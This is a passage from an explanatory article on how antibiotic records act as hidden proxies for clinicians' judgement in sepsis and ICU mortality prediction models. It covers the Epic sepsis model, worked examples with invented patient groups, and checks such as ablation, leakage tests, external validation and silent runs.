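- It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns.
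- It adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, an international consensus from 2016. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.
- It now recommends that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. All four systems in the validation study had done so.

Any of these could have raised the score. Measuring the antibiotics' contribution would require training version 2 with and without the antibiotic data on the same patients, and no one appears to have published this comparison.

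It is unclear whether the model still uses antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists "medication administration" among the kinds of input version 2 uses, but does not name the drugs. Tuttle and colleagues report that the model has 66 features chosen from 900 candidates, but do not list them. Epic gives the full details only to its customers. A model described as "relying less" on antibiotic orders may still use them, and a record of doses given could carry much of the same information.

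Outsiders don't know whether Version 2 includes antibiotics, so it can't settle the argument about treatment variables. It shows either that a sepsis model can do well without them or that a model can include them and still rank patients well before the first order.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

### Antibiotics inside the definition of sepsis

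Even when a sepsis model's inputs exclude antibiotics, the study still depends on them through the Sepsis-3 definition. That definition requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, so they infer it from a culture and antibiotics. In the four-system study, suspected infection required a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first given between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.

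A patient whose sepsis nobody notices does not meet this definition, so if the model gives that patient a high score, the researchers count it as a false alarm. A test "before clinicians act" can therefore cover only patients for whom clinicians eventually acted. It measures whether the model was faster than the clinicians, but not whether it could find the patients they missed.

The definition of sepsis can also hide a model's dependence on clinical judgement. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2, again silently, on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only the predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. But they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 by the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already excluded nearly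 all predictions made after those orders, and the extra restriction had few left to remove.

That date does not take lactate tests into account. When the researchers kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation under any of their three definitions of sepsis. The fall may partly reflect a change in the patients. Another measure of performance, which tends to rise when the outcome is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restricted group probably had a higher proportion of sepsis. Although the drop is noticeable, 0.75 is still far higher than version 1's AUROC in Michigan.

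In the two intensive care datasets that Do and colleagues report, every patient with sepsis had received antibiotics, by definition. So had 50% of the patients without sepsis in Berlin and 67% of those in Boston. Because of this built-in link, a flag for any antibiotic during the stay would have an AUROC for sepsis of 0.75 in Berlin and 0.66 in Boston, without any physiological data. The difference between the two sites comes entirely from how often doctors gave antibiotics to patients without sepsis.

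### The same patients in a second hospital

Differences in prescribing can harm a mortality model even though the definition of death does not involve antibiotics. In the first version of the 2,000-patient example, the drug has no effect, and doctors treat 90% of the severely ill and 30% of the rest. Suppose a second hospital has 2,000 identical patients, but its doctors give antibiotics to 90% of all patients.

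| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 960 | 1,800 |
| Deaths among the treated | 237 (24.7%) | 279 (15.5%) |
| Untreated | 1,040 | 200 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 73 (7.0%) | 31 (15.5%) |
| AUROC of the antibiotic flag | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The same 310 patients die in each hospital. But in the second, doctors prescribe antibiotics to severely ill and less ill patients at the same rate, so receiving an antibiotic is unrelated to severity. A model from the first hospital would predict a 24.7% risk of death for treated patients and 7.0% for untreated ones, when the actual risk is 15.5% in both groups. It would predict 458 deaths in total instead of 310.

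A real model would have inputs besides the antibiotic flag, so we repeat the comparison with the incomplete charts, which show severity for only half of the severely ill. In the first hospital, adding the flag to charted severity raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. In the second hospital, without retraining, the models with and without the flag both have an AUROC of 0.64, so adding the flag no longer helps.

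The flag harms calibration even more. In the second hospital, where 310 patients died, the model without the flag predicts 310 deaths and the model with it predicts 416. The model with the flag performed better in the first hospital, so a researcher who tested both only there would have chosen it.

Leaving the flag out does not protect a model from every change in prescribing. In the version where the drug works, a hospital that treats more patients will have fewer deaths, and a model that ignores treatment can't account for this. It would predict 328 deaths in the second hospital, where 318 would occur. But an error of 10 deaths is much smaller than one of 106 or 148. In this example, the prescribing policy matters mostly for what it indicates about severity, and only a little for the drug's effect on deaths.

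The example favors leaving treatment out of the model, because only prescribing changes. Real hospitals also differ in which tests staff order, how often they take vital signs and which patients they admit to intensive care, and these differences affect even models that contain no drugs.

### Moving real models between hospitals

Do and colleagues trained a sepsis model on the Boston database and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units in Berlin. The model's inputs were mainly vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers do not mention antibiotics. The AUROC still fell from 0.84 to 0.67. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, false alarms for patients without sepsis rose from 0.25 to 0.55 an hour.

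Several things could explain this. In Berlin, 43% of patients were on vasopressors, compared with 13% in Boston. The model also had inputs showing whether each measurement was missing, and the researchers acknowledge that these may encode local testing habits. They had no culture results from Berlin, so they counted a patient as having a suspected infection only after at least three days of antibiotics. Prescribing could therefore have affected the result through the definition of sepsis, even though the model had no antibiotic input.

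The performance of version 1 of the Epic model also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. These are differences in patients rather than prescribing, although the two are probably correlated.

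Local training helps a model fit a hospital's habits, but hospitals may still need different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though each had trained the model on its own patients. A hospital also has to repeat the training if its doctors change how they work.

Mortality models have performed worse in new hospitals both with and without drug inputs. The model that Uddin and colleagues rebuilt without medication data ranked patients less well outside Boston. Murray and colleagues' models, which included a medication score, also ranked patients less well when tested in Oregon. The drug inputs alone don't seem to explain why Murray's regression collapsed there, because the random forest had the same inputs and held up much better.

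### When alerts change the prescribing

A model can also change a hospital's prescribing policy. Suppose the first hospital in the example installs a sepsis alert that is not very selective, and doctors respond by giving antibiotics to half of the patients they would otherwise have left untreated. The drug still has no effect, and the same 310 patients die.

The hospital now has 1,480 treated patients instead of 960. Its mortality model, which uses the antibiotic flag, assigns each of them a 24.7% risk of death, although only 18.5% of them die. The total number of predicted deaths rises from 310 to 402, even though patients are no sicker and the model has not changed. A manager who looked only at the predictions might conclude that the hospital was admitting sicker patients, or that its doctors had saved 92 lives.

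In the Cleveland trial, Tarabichi and colleagues found no difference in how many patients received antibiotics with the alerts, so a yes/no antibiotic flag would not have been affected. But the alerts brought the median first dose forward by about 40 minutes, which would have affected a model that used time to first dose. If doctors had treated the sickest patients soonest in its training data, the model would have rated patients as sicker because the alerts sped up their treatment.

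Feedback of this kind also makes a model hard to evaluate once a hospital is using it. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics. If the patient also has organ dysfunction, those orders complete the Sepsis-3 definition, and the prediction counts as correct partly because the alert prompted them. In the four-system study, clinicians saw version 2's alerts throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy. They note that the rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts.

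The same concern applies to the results from before clinicians' first orders. If an alert causes the order, the model will appear to have predicted it. The silent tests don't have this problem, and in both, the AUROC for highest scores was similar to the four-system results (0.86 and 0.89). Feedback is therefore unlikely to explain most of version 2's performance.

With a mortality model, feedback would usually work in the other direction. If the model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die, and treatment then saves the patient, the prediction counts as a false alarm, so the model's measured accuracy falls as its warnings help save more patients.

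It is also hard to tell from records whether alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of in-hospital death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. They think the result could easily be biased, because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff looking harder for sepsis will find more mild cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

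### How much of this applies to mortality models?

No one appears to have published a test like that of Kamran and colleagues for a model that predicts death in intensive care. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is a poor guide to what such a test would find, because Version 1's developers had tied its outcome to clinicians' actions, whereas death is the same outcome whatever the doctors suspected. Many mortality models also make a single prediction at a fixed hour, which avoids the problem with using highest scores.

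There may also be little data from before clinicians act on which to test a model. Patients often reach intensive care because a doctor has already recognised that they are very ill, and many arrive on antibiotics. For those patients, clinicians acted before the unit had collected any data for the model to use. An early warning could matter for the patients who deteriorate later in the stay from something new, such as pneumonia on day 5, but a model that runs once at hour 24 can't provide it.

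Sepsis models seem to be weaker in intensive care. In the Mass General Brigham study, version 2's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to ICU patients being harder to tell apart, since nearly all of them have abnormal measurements and are at high risk. The same difficulty applies to mortality models, and it could make a doctor's private judgement more valuable as an input. It would also make a model that relies on that judgement more vulnerable when the doctors change.

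In *MIMIC-Sepsis*, adding treatment inputs hardly changed the AUROC for death, so a model without them should lose little performance in the hospital where it was trained. But those models were trained and tested in one hospital. Researchers have not reported how the same mortality model, trained with and without antibiotics, performs in a hospital that prescribes differently.

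## Finding and removing treatment proxies before deployment

No single test can tell a hospital whether a mortality model depends too heavily on antibiotic records. How much dependence is acceptable varies with the model's use, and other inputs may hold the same information after developers delete the antibiotics. A developer or hospital can learn most of what it needs from nine checks:

1. State what the estimate is for and when the model makes it.
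2. List where each input comes from and when staff could first see it.
3. Rebuild each patient's record as it stood at the prediction time.
4. Compare a model that uses only treatments, one that uses only physiology, and one that uses both.
5. Retrain the full model without any of the antibiotic variables.
6. Test the model on predictions made before the first order.
7. Switch the antibiotic input while holding everything else fixed.
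8. Test the model at hospitals that prescribe differently.
9. Run the model silently on live data.

The framework of Yang and colleagues separates four sources of concern. Correct timestamps remove only the first in this table, which helps explain why so many checks are necessary.

| Concern | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Information from after the prediction time | Total antibiotic hours over the whole stay | Use only what staff could see at the time |
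| Clinical judgement in the inputs | A meropenem order placed before the prediction | Trace the input's origin and test the model before such orders exist |
| Clinical judgement in the outcome | A study that dates sepsis by the first antibiotic | Explain what the outcome means and how clinicians confirm it |
| Treatment that changes the outcome | Antibiotics prevent a death that the model predicted | State that the prediction assumes usual care |

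For a mortality model, judgement enters the outcome mainly through decisions to withdraw treatment, which partly determine when a patient dies.

Yang and colleagues claim that leakage checks, overall performance and external validation "neither address nor answer" the two questions that matter before deployment: whether the information behind a model's accuracy exists when doctors most need help, and whether anyone has shown that the model still works when conditions change.

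A constructed case shows that a model can pass a leakage check and still alert only after a doctor has recognized the risk. Suppose a doctor's concern at 01:00 perfectly predicts a complication and leads to an order. The model reads the order at 02:00 and raises an alert, and the complication occurs at 10:00. The AUROC is 1 and the alert comes eight hours before the complication, using no future data, but it also comes an hour after the doctor's concern.

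The claim is too strong for external validation. Testing a model at a hospital with different prescribing habits can show whether it still performs well there, and the framework itself requires validation at the hospital that will use the model. But an ordinary external validation doesn't give separate results for patients whose treatment hasn't begun. The framework is also only a proposal, and Yang and colleagues analysed no data, so they can't show that hospitals that follow it choose better models.

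### State the use and list the inputs

Deciding which inputs are acceptable requires a more specific purpose than "predicting ICU mortality". A useful statement of purpose names the patients, the prediction time, the period in which deaths count, and the person who will act on the estimate. One example is "at hour 24, estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital, so that doctors can discuss prognosis with families". Another is "at hour 24, alert doctors to patients whose severe illness they have not recognised".

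The developer then lists every input. Yang and colleagues recommend recording when staff collected the information, when the result existed and when clinicians could see it, as well as whether it came from routine monitoring, a protocol or somebody's suspicion. Part of such a list might look like this:

| Input | Why the record exists | When the model may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Routine monitoring | When the system stores the reading |
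| Lactate | Routine in some units, suspicion in others | When the laboratory releases the result |
| Meropenem dose | A doctor decided to treat | When the system stores the nurse's entry |
| Vancomycin level | The patient is already on vancomycin | When the laboratory releases the result |
| Total fluid | Routine charting, but it includes fluid that carries drugs | When the nurse charts it |
| "Possible sepsis" in a note | A clinician wrote down a suspicion | When the clinician files the note |
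| Planned length of treatment | A doctor's order, which may change later | Only if the system keeps the original plan |

The list can show that an input arrives too late or depends on a clinician's decision, but not how much the model relies on that input.

### Rebuild the record

Developers can test for temporal leakage by running their data preparation code twice. Albu and colleagues recommend processing the full admission, then processing it again piece by piece up to each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same model inputs for each prediction time. For the patient who began a seven-day course of meropenem at hour 6, a variable for total antibiotic hours at hour 24 would be 168 in the first run and 18 in the second, which shows that the first run included later treatment.

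The test doesn't work if the timestamps are wrong. When a database gives every order a time of midnight, an order from Tuesday afternoon appears in both versions of Tuesday morning's record, so the two runs agree even though both are wrong. The same can happen when a doctor shortens a course and the system overwrites the planned stop time. Albu and colleagues therefore also suggest reading a random sample of admissions to check that events occur in a sensible order.

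The choice of patients needs the same scrutiny as the inputs. A developer who selects "patients with pneumonia" by their discharge codes has used information that nobody had at hour 24, even if every input was available by then.

### Retrain with and without treatments

The next comparison follows the design of the Boston study of test orders, but with treatments instead of orders. All three models should use the same patients and data split and get the same amount of tuning. If adding treatments to physiology clearly improves performance, the comparison can't show whether the gain comes from a doctor's bedside impression, an effect of the drug or a local habit.

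Retraining the model without antibiotic data is a narrower test. The developer has to remove all the antibiotic variables together: the yes/no flag, time to first dose, number of drugs, days of therapy and drug levels. If any of these remains, the model can use it in place of the others.

The invented group of 2,000 patients shows how a single ablation can mislead. In the version with incomplete charts, the antibiotic has no effect, and the charts record severe illness for only half of the patients who have it. Suppose doctors also order a blood culture for 95% of the patients they treat with antibiotics and 10% of those they don't.

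| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Antibiotic flag | 0.67 |
| Charted severity | 0.64 |
| Charted severity and antibiotic flag | 0.72 |
| Charted severity and culture flag | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.72 |

Removing both the antibiotic flag and the culture flag from the full model lowers the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.64. Removing only the antibiotic flag lowers it by just 0.01, and removing only the culture flag makes no difference, so a developer who tested each flag separately might wrongly conclude that the model barely uses doctors' decisions.

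Hiding a group of inputs from a finished model takes less computation than retraining the model without them. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021) did this in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, using models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at four German hospitals. None of the models predicted death. Hiding laboratory results lowered the AUROC for sepsis by 0.04 to 0.09, whereas hiding medications lowered it by 0.001 or less.

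The medication result is weak evidence that drug records don't matter, because only two of the hospitals supplied medication data, and it appeared in only 14% and 7% of their sepsis training records. Hiding inputs also tests only how the existing model performs when the data are missing. Finding out how well a new model could do without them would require retraining.

### Why importance scores mislead

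Developers often look for proxies by using importance scores, which rank inputs by how much they contribute to a model. These scores are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, as a culture and an antibiotic usually are.

One kind of score measures how much worse predictions become without an input. *Feature Importance* (2023) gives the formula for a linear model, in which each input X has a weight β:

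importance of X₁ = β₁² × the average squared error when the other inputs predict X₁

If the other inputs predict X₁ perfectly, its importance is zero, however large its weight. In the 2,000-patient example, the culture flag explains about 72% of the variance in the antibiotic flag. Adding the culture flag to a linear model that contained only the antibiotic flag would therefore reduce the antibiotic flag's importance by about 72% if its weight stayed the same.

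SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), probably the most popular method, divides each prediction among the inputs. It averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added to the model, a rule taken from game theory. The arithmetic is easier to follow when the same rule is applied to the AUROC. With two inputs, the antibiotic flag and charted severity, the flag adds 0.168 to the chance level of 0.5 if it is added first and 0.084 if it is added second. Its share is the average, 0.126, and charted severity's share is 0.098.

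With the culture flag included, severity gets 0.086, the antibiotic flag 0.079 and the culture flag 0.060. Severity now ranks first, but the full model is exactly as accurate as before and depends just as much on doctors' decisions.

SHAP can split credit between two correlated inputs, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that it sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one. The paper's remedy is to remove the lower-ranked input of a correlated pair, unless that input is among the ten most important. That may be sensible for credit scoring, but in a mortality model it could remove the antibiotic flag and keep the culture flag.

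A better remedy is to score related inputs together. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) does this with hospital data by adding the SHAP values of similar inputs, which requires no retraining. In the example, the two flags together get 0.138 of the AUROC, well above severity's 0.086. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among patients and measures how much the model's performance drops, also underestimates the importance of correlated inputs. *Covered Information Disentanglement* (2021) mentions shuffling them together as one option, though this no longer separates their contributions. Both methods require knowing which inputs to group.

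The ranking can also depend on which model the developer chooses. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) compared the best model for a set of intensive care data with 350 others that were nearly as good, and the overall ranking of variables changed. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was among the top seven variables in 19 of those models.

Even a perfect importance score would not show why an order was placed. Yang and colleagues describe two hospitals whose records would be identical. In one, doctors place an order when they notice a patient deteriorating. In the other, a protocol triggers the order automatically, whatever the doctors think. A model would rely on the order equally in both hospitals, but it would be copying a doctor's judgement only in the first. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as the reasons Ghent's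 doctors entered for each prescription.

Importance scores can still expose gross errors, but a low score for antibiotics is much less informative.

### How the signal returns

After developers delete the antibiotic variables, the model can recover much of the same information from other records:

- **Cultures.** Doctors usually order them shortly before starting antibiotics. Even a negative result shows that somebody suspected an infection.
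- **Fluid volumes.** If the pharmacy dilutes each dose of meropenem in 100 ml, three doses a day add 300 ml to the patient's fluid intake. Doctors also give larger volumes of fluid to patients with suspected sepsis.
- **Notes.** A phrase such as "day 2 of meropenem" contains both the drug and the length of treatment.
- **Missing values and drug levels.** A missing lactate result or a vancomycin level can reveal a doctor's decision, as described earlier.

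After deleting the antibiotic flag, a developer can measure how much of its information remains in the other inputs by training a second model to predict the flag from them. In the example, charted severity predicts the flag with an AUROC of 0.63, while the culture flag alone reaches 0.93.

If the remaining inputs predict the antibiotic flag well, that doesn't prove that the mortality model uses this information. Some of the information is also legitimate, since fever and low blood pressure lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics and would belong in any model of physiology. Developers can compare how well routine measurements alone predict the flag with how well the full set of remaining inputs does. If the full set does much better, the developer should look for the inputs responsible.

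### Three ways to exclude treatment

Deleting antibiotic orders and drug levels is the simplest method and the easiest for others to check, but other variables, such as lactate results and fluid totals, can still indicate treatment. Deleting those too would remove information about the patient's condition. A reasonable compromise for a warning model is to delete the orders and drug levels, keep routine measurements, and report how well the remaining inputs predict treatment.

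Another method ends each patient's observation window at the first antibiotic. This removes everything that followed the decision to treat, including cultures and fluids ordered at the same time, but it can create a new leak. If a patient treated at hour 6 contributes 6 hours of data and an untreated patient contributes 24, the number of heart rate readings indicates who received treatment.

To avoid this, the developer can make the prediction at the same hour for every patient and include only those who have not yet received antibiotics. The resulting model covers fewer patients and excludes anyone who arrived in the unit already on antibiotics. Like those of any model trained only on untreated patients, its estimates also do not measure the risk of withholding antibiotics.

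Keyword lists remove inputs whose names contain particular words. Sun and colleagues used them because their inputs included terms extracted from clinical notes. They had already left out diagnosis codes from the current stay, which Ramadan and colleagues later showed can reveal the outcome. Their sepsis list removed terms containing "sepsis", "septic", the German "septisch" or "SIRS" (an older set of criteria for sepsis). It also removed results for procalcitonin and interleukin-6, another marker of inflammation.

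A term such as "meropenem" or "blood culture" would pass through that filter. The list for kidney injury did include a drug, the diuretic furosemide, but the list applied only to terms from the notes and to laboratory results, so furosemide could remain in the medication records.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their medication data may still contain leaks. They explain that only two hospitals had drug records, that neither used standard drug codes, and that the records had little effect on the models. They planned to map the drugs to the international ATC classification and filter them by code. That would be more reliable than matching names, since the codes for antibacterial drugs that act throughout the body all start with J01.

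Whichever method developers choose, they should check the inputs of the finished model. Nieto, Aya and colleagues predicted death in intensive care for 997 patients in Bogotá in *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients* (2026). They write that they excluded length of stay, which nobody knows in advance, and therapeutic objective, which expresses clinical intent. But in their results, therapeutic objective is the second most influential input and length of stay is the fifth.

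The paper doesn't explain the contradiction, so a reader can't tell which variables the final model used. If it used both, its AUROC of 0.949 probably overstates how well it would work at the bedside. If the ranking came from an earlier version of the model, it doesn't apply to the final one.

Nieto and colleagues also kept vasopressors, ventilation and methylene blue, a drug doctors usually reserve for shock that has not responded to other treatment. Ventilatory support was the most influential input. That is awkward for a tool meant to identify patients who need intensive organ support, because some of them are already receiving it.

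### Predictions before the first order

To test whether a model works before clinicians act, researchers need a recognition proxy, an event in the record that marks the time by which clinicians had noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues compare four kinds. The times below are for the invented patient whose doctor ordered meropenem at 14:00.

| Recognition proxy | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
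| A note that mentions possible sepsis | 13:10 | Doctors may write notes late or not at all |
| A blood culture order | 13:40 | A protocol may have triggered it |
| The first antibiotic order | 14:00 | The doctor has already decided to treat |
| A diagnosis code for sepsis | After discharge | It is far too late to mark recognition |

If the model first rates this patient as high risk at 13:50, it does so ten minutes before the antibiotic order, ten minutes after the culture order and 40 minutes after the note. A developer who chose the proxy after seeing the results could report whichever comparison looked best.

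Yang and colleagues want researchers to choose the proxy in advance and repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives. Researchers should also explain how they treated routine screening orders and patients with no qualifying event. Kamran and colleagues, and later Wong's team, used the earliest of several orders, which is stricter than using antibiotics alone. Even then, a good result shows only that the model's prediction came before the order, since the doctor may have been worried for an hour before placing it.

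The patients and time windows also have to be comparable. For a mortality model, researchers could take everyone in the unit at hour 6 who has no antibiotic order yet, predict death over the next seven days, and repeat this at hours 12 and 24. This tests each model on the same patients at the same moment, and no patient gets a higher score merely by staying longer.

In the 2,000-patient example, 1,040 patients are still untreated at the prediction time. The AUROC of the model with charted severity and the antibiotic flag falls from 0.72 among all patients to 0.57 in this group. The flag explains only part of this drop, since a model that never had it also falls, from 0.64 to 0.57. Doctors have already treated most of the severely ill, so the remaining patients are harder to rank. Yang and colleagues make the same point, and advise against using such a drop to measure how much clinical judgement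 contributed. The AUROC of 0.57 is more useful than the size of the drop because it describes how the model would perform on the patients it is supposed to find.

Some developers make a stronger claim, that their model detects deterioration before clinicians do. To test this claim, Yang and colleagues ask for an independent judgement of when the deterioration first became recognisable. In their example, reviewers assess patients three days after pancreatic surgery using only what was in the record by 06:00. The reviewers don't know which patients later had complications or what the model predicted.

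Suppose reviewers see no worrying change in a patient's record at 06:00 but do see one at 12:00, and the first order comes at 14:00. An alert at 13:00 would support the claim. An alert at 05:00 would be a forecast, since there was nothing yet to recognise, and an alert at 09:00 would be ambiguous. One well-timed alert could be luck, so the model would also have to reliably distinguish patients who have such changes from those who don't.

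This review would take a lot of clinicians' time, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much. The review is unnecessary for a model that only forecasts death.

### Switching the antibiotic input

A developer can also change the antibiotic flag in a patient's record from "yes" to "no" and leave everything else the same. In the example without cultures, this lowers the estimated risk from 18.7% to 6.0% for a patient with an unremarkable chart, but does not change it for a patient whose chart already shows severe illness. The test therefore identifies the patients whose estimates depend most on the flag.

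If the model has other inputs that depend on antibiotics, switching only the antibiotic flag can create an impossible record, such as a patient with vancomycin in the blood but no antibiotic on the chart. The training data contain no such patients, and the model's mortality estimate may barely change because the vancomycin level still indicates treatment. Changing all the related inputs together is better.

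Developers can test a model by replaying real patient records, which avoids inventing patients who could not exist. They compare the model's estimated risk of death just before a doctor orders meropenem with its estimate just afterwards, when usually little else in the record has changed. If the estimate jumps from 10% to 20% within a minute, the model is responding to the order.

As with the blood-pressure drugs in PREDICT, the change in the estimate doesn't show what the treatment does.

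### Hospitals that prescribe differently

Before choosing a second hospital, researchers should compare its antibiotic prescribing with the first hospital's. They can use the physiology-only model to sort each hospital's patients into risk bands, then calculate the share of patients in each band who receive antibiotics. If the shares are nearly the same at both hospitals, the second provides only a weak test of whether the model being tested depends on prescribing habits.

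The overall prescribing rate isn't enough, as Yang and colleagues show with another constructed example. In each of two groups of clinicians, half the patients have the condition and half receive an order. The orders are right 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A model trained on an equal mix of the two groups predicts a 75% risk for patients with an order and 25% for those without.

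That estimate is too low for the more accurate group, where 90% of patients with an order have the condition, and too high for the other, where 60% do. In the less accurate group, the model's average squared error is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% risk. A hospital that monitored only the number of orders would see no difference between the groups.

Researchers should test versions of the model with and without antibiotics at a second hospital, without changing either, and compare calibration as well as AUROC. If only the version with antibiotics gets much worse, a difference in prescribing is a likely cause. If both get worse, something else probably differs between the hospitals too.

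Sun and colleagues' results show how hard it is to explain a loss of performance without this comparison. Their delirium model, developed at one hospital, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the day of admission at a heart and diabetes centre, where a locally trained model reached 0.75. But the hospitals also used different codes for laboratory tests, and the software discarded any value that was not in the training data, so the loss may have had little to do with how doctors prescribed.

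A developer with data from only one hospital can run a weaker test by comparing units, or by comparing the years before and after a change in antibiotic policy.

### Running the model silently

Yang and colleagues recommend a silent run, in which the model makes predictions on live data that the patients' care team does not see. A silent run can reveal delays, missing data and patients the system does not cover, and it measures performance at the stage of care where the hospital plans to use the model. It also prevents the model's alerts from influencing what clinicians order.

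The hospital should save every input as the model received it. Developers can then rebuild the inputs from the database a few months later and compare the two versions. Any difference means that an entry arrived late or that someone changed it afterwards. This comparison catches the overwritten stop times and midnight orders that the earlier replay would miss.

It also tests whether the hospital can reproduce the developers' data preparation. Albu and colleagues warn against correcting training records by hand, since nobody will make the same corrections to live data before each prediction.

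A short silent run may reveal technical faults but is unlikely to measure accuracy well. A unit with 1,200 admissions a year and 10% mortality has about ten deaths a month, and only 120 a year. A silent run also can't show that the model helps patients. To test that, the hospital has to show clinicians the predictions and compare patient outcomes with those under care without them, ideally in a randomised trial.

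### What the reporting and bias checklists cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting guideline that applies to nearly all medical prediction models. It lists 27 items that researchers should report, including the treatments patients received, how the analysis handled those treatments, and how each predictor was defined and when and how it was measured. Readers of a paper that followed this advice could tell whether "total antibiotic hours" included hours after the prediction time. But TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting, so a paper can follow it and still describe a model with poorly chosen inputs.

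*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the quality of a model. It has 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation, covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, the section on predictors covers whether they are available when the model is meant to be used.

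*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, rated a whole section of a model's bias assessment as high risk if any question in that section was answered "no" or "probably no". A mortality model that makes predictions at hour 24 using antibiotic totals from the whole stay should therefore be rated at high risk of bias for its predictors, because those totals can include doses given after hour 24.

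A flag for any antibiotic by hour 24 would pass the same question, because the information was available. The flag also falls outside the tool's definition of data leakage, which covers only development data that gets into the evaluation. An assessor could still object under "applicability", which concerns whether a model suits its intended use, but only if they notice that the patients who most need a warning will usually have no antibiotic order.

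### One antibiotic variable, two uses

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to keep one model input, which indicates whether the administration record contained any antibiotic dose by hour 24. Its patients are the 2,000 from the example with incomplete charts, and the model makes its predictions at hour 24.

The first proposed use is to help doctors discuss prognosis with families on the second day. The dose is in the record by then, and the flag improves the ranking of patients without harming calibration in this hospital.

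The hospital should keep the flag for this use only while its doctors prescribe antibiotics as they do now. They treat 41% of patients with unremarkable charts, and someone has to monitor that share and recalibrate the model if the share changes. Doctors should also know that the estimate assumes usual care and that they can't use it to decide whether to stop treatment.

The second proposed use is to alert doctors to severely ill patients whom they have missed. For the 30 such patients in the example, the antibiotic flag is "no" and lowers the estimate, so the hospital should remove it. It should also remove the culture flag, because with that flag alone the estimate for those without a culture would be 6.5%, far below their true risk of 40%.

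Without either flag, the model gives these 30 patients the same 11.2% risk of death as every other patient with an unremarkable chart. An alert threshold of 10% would catch all 30, but it would also trigger an alert for everyone else in the unit. The hospital should leave out the antibiotic variable, and it should not use the model for warnings until its developers find measurements that distinguish these 30 patients from the rest.
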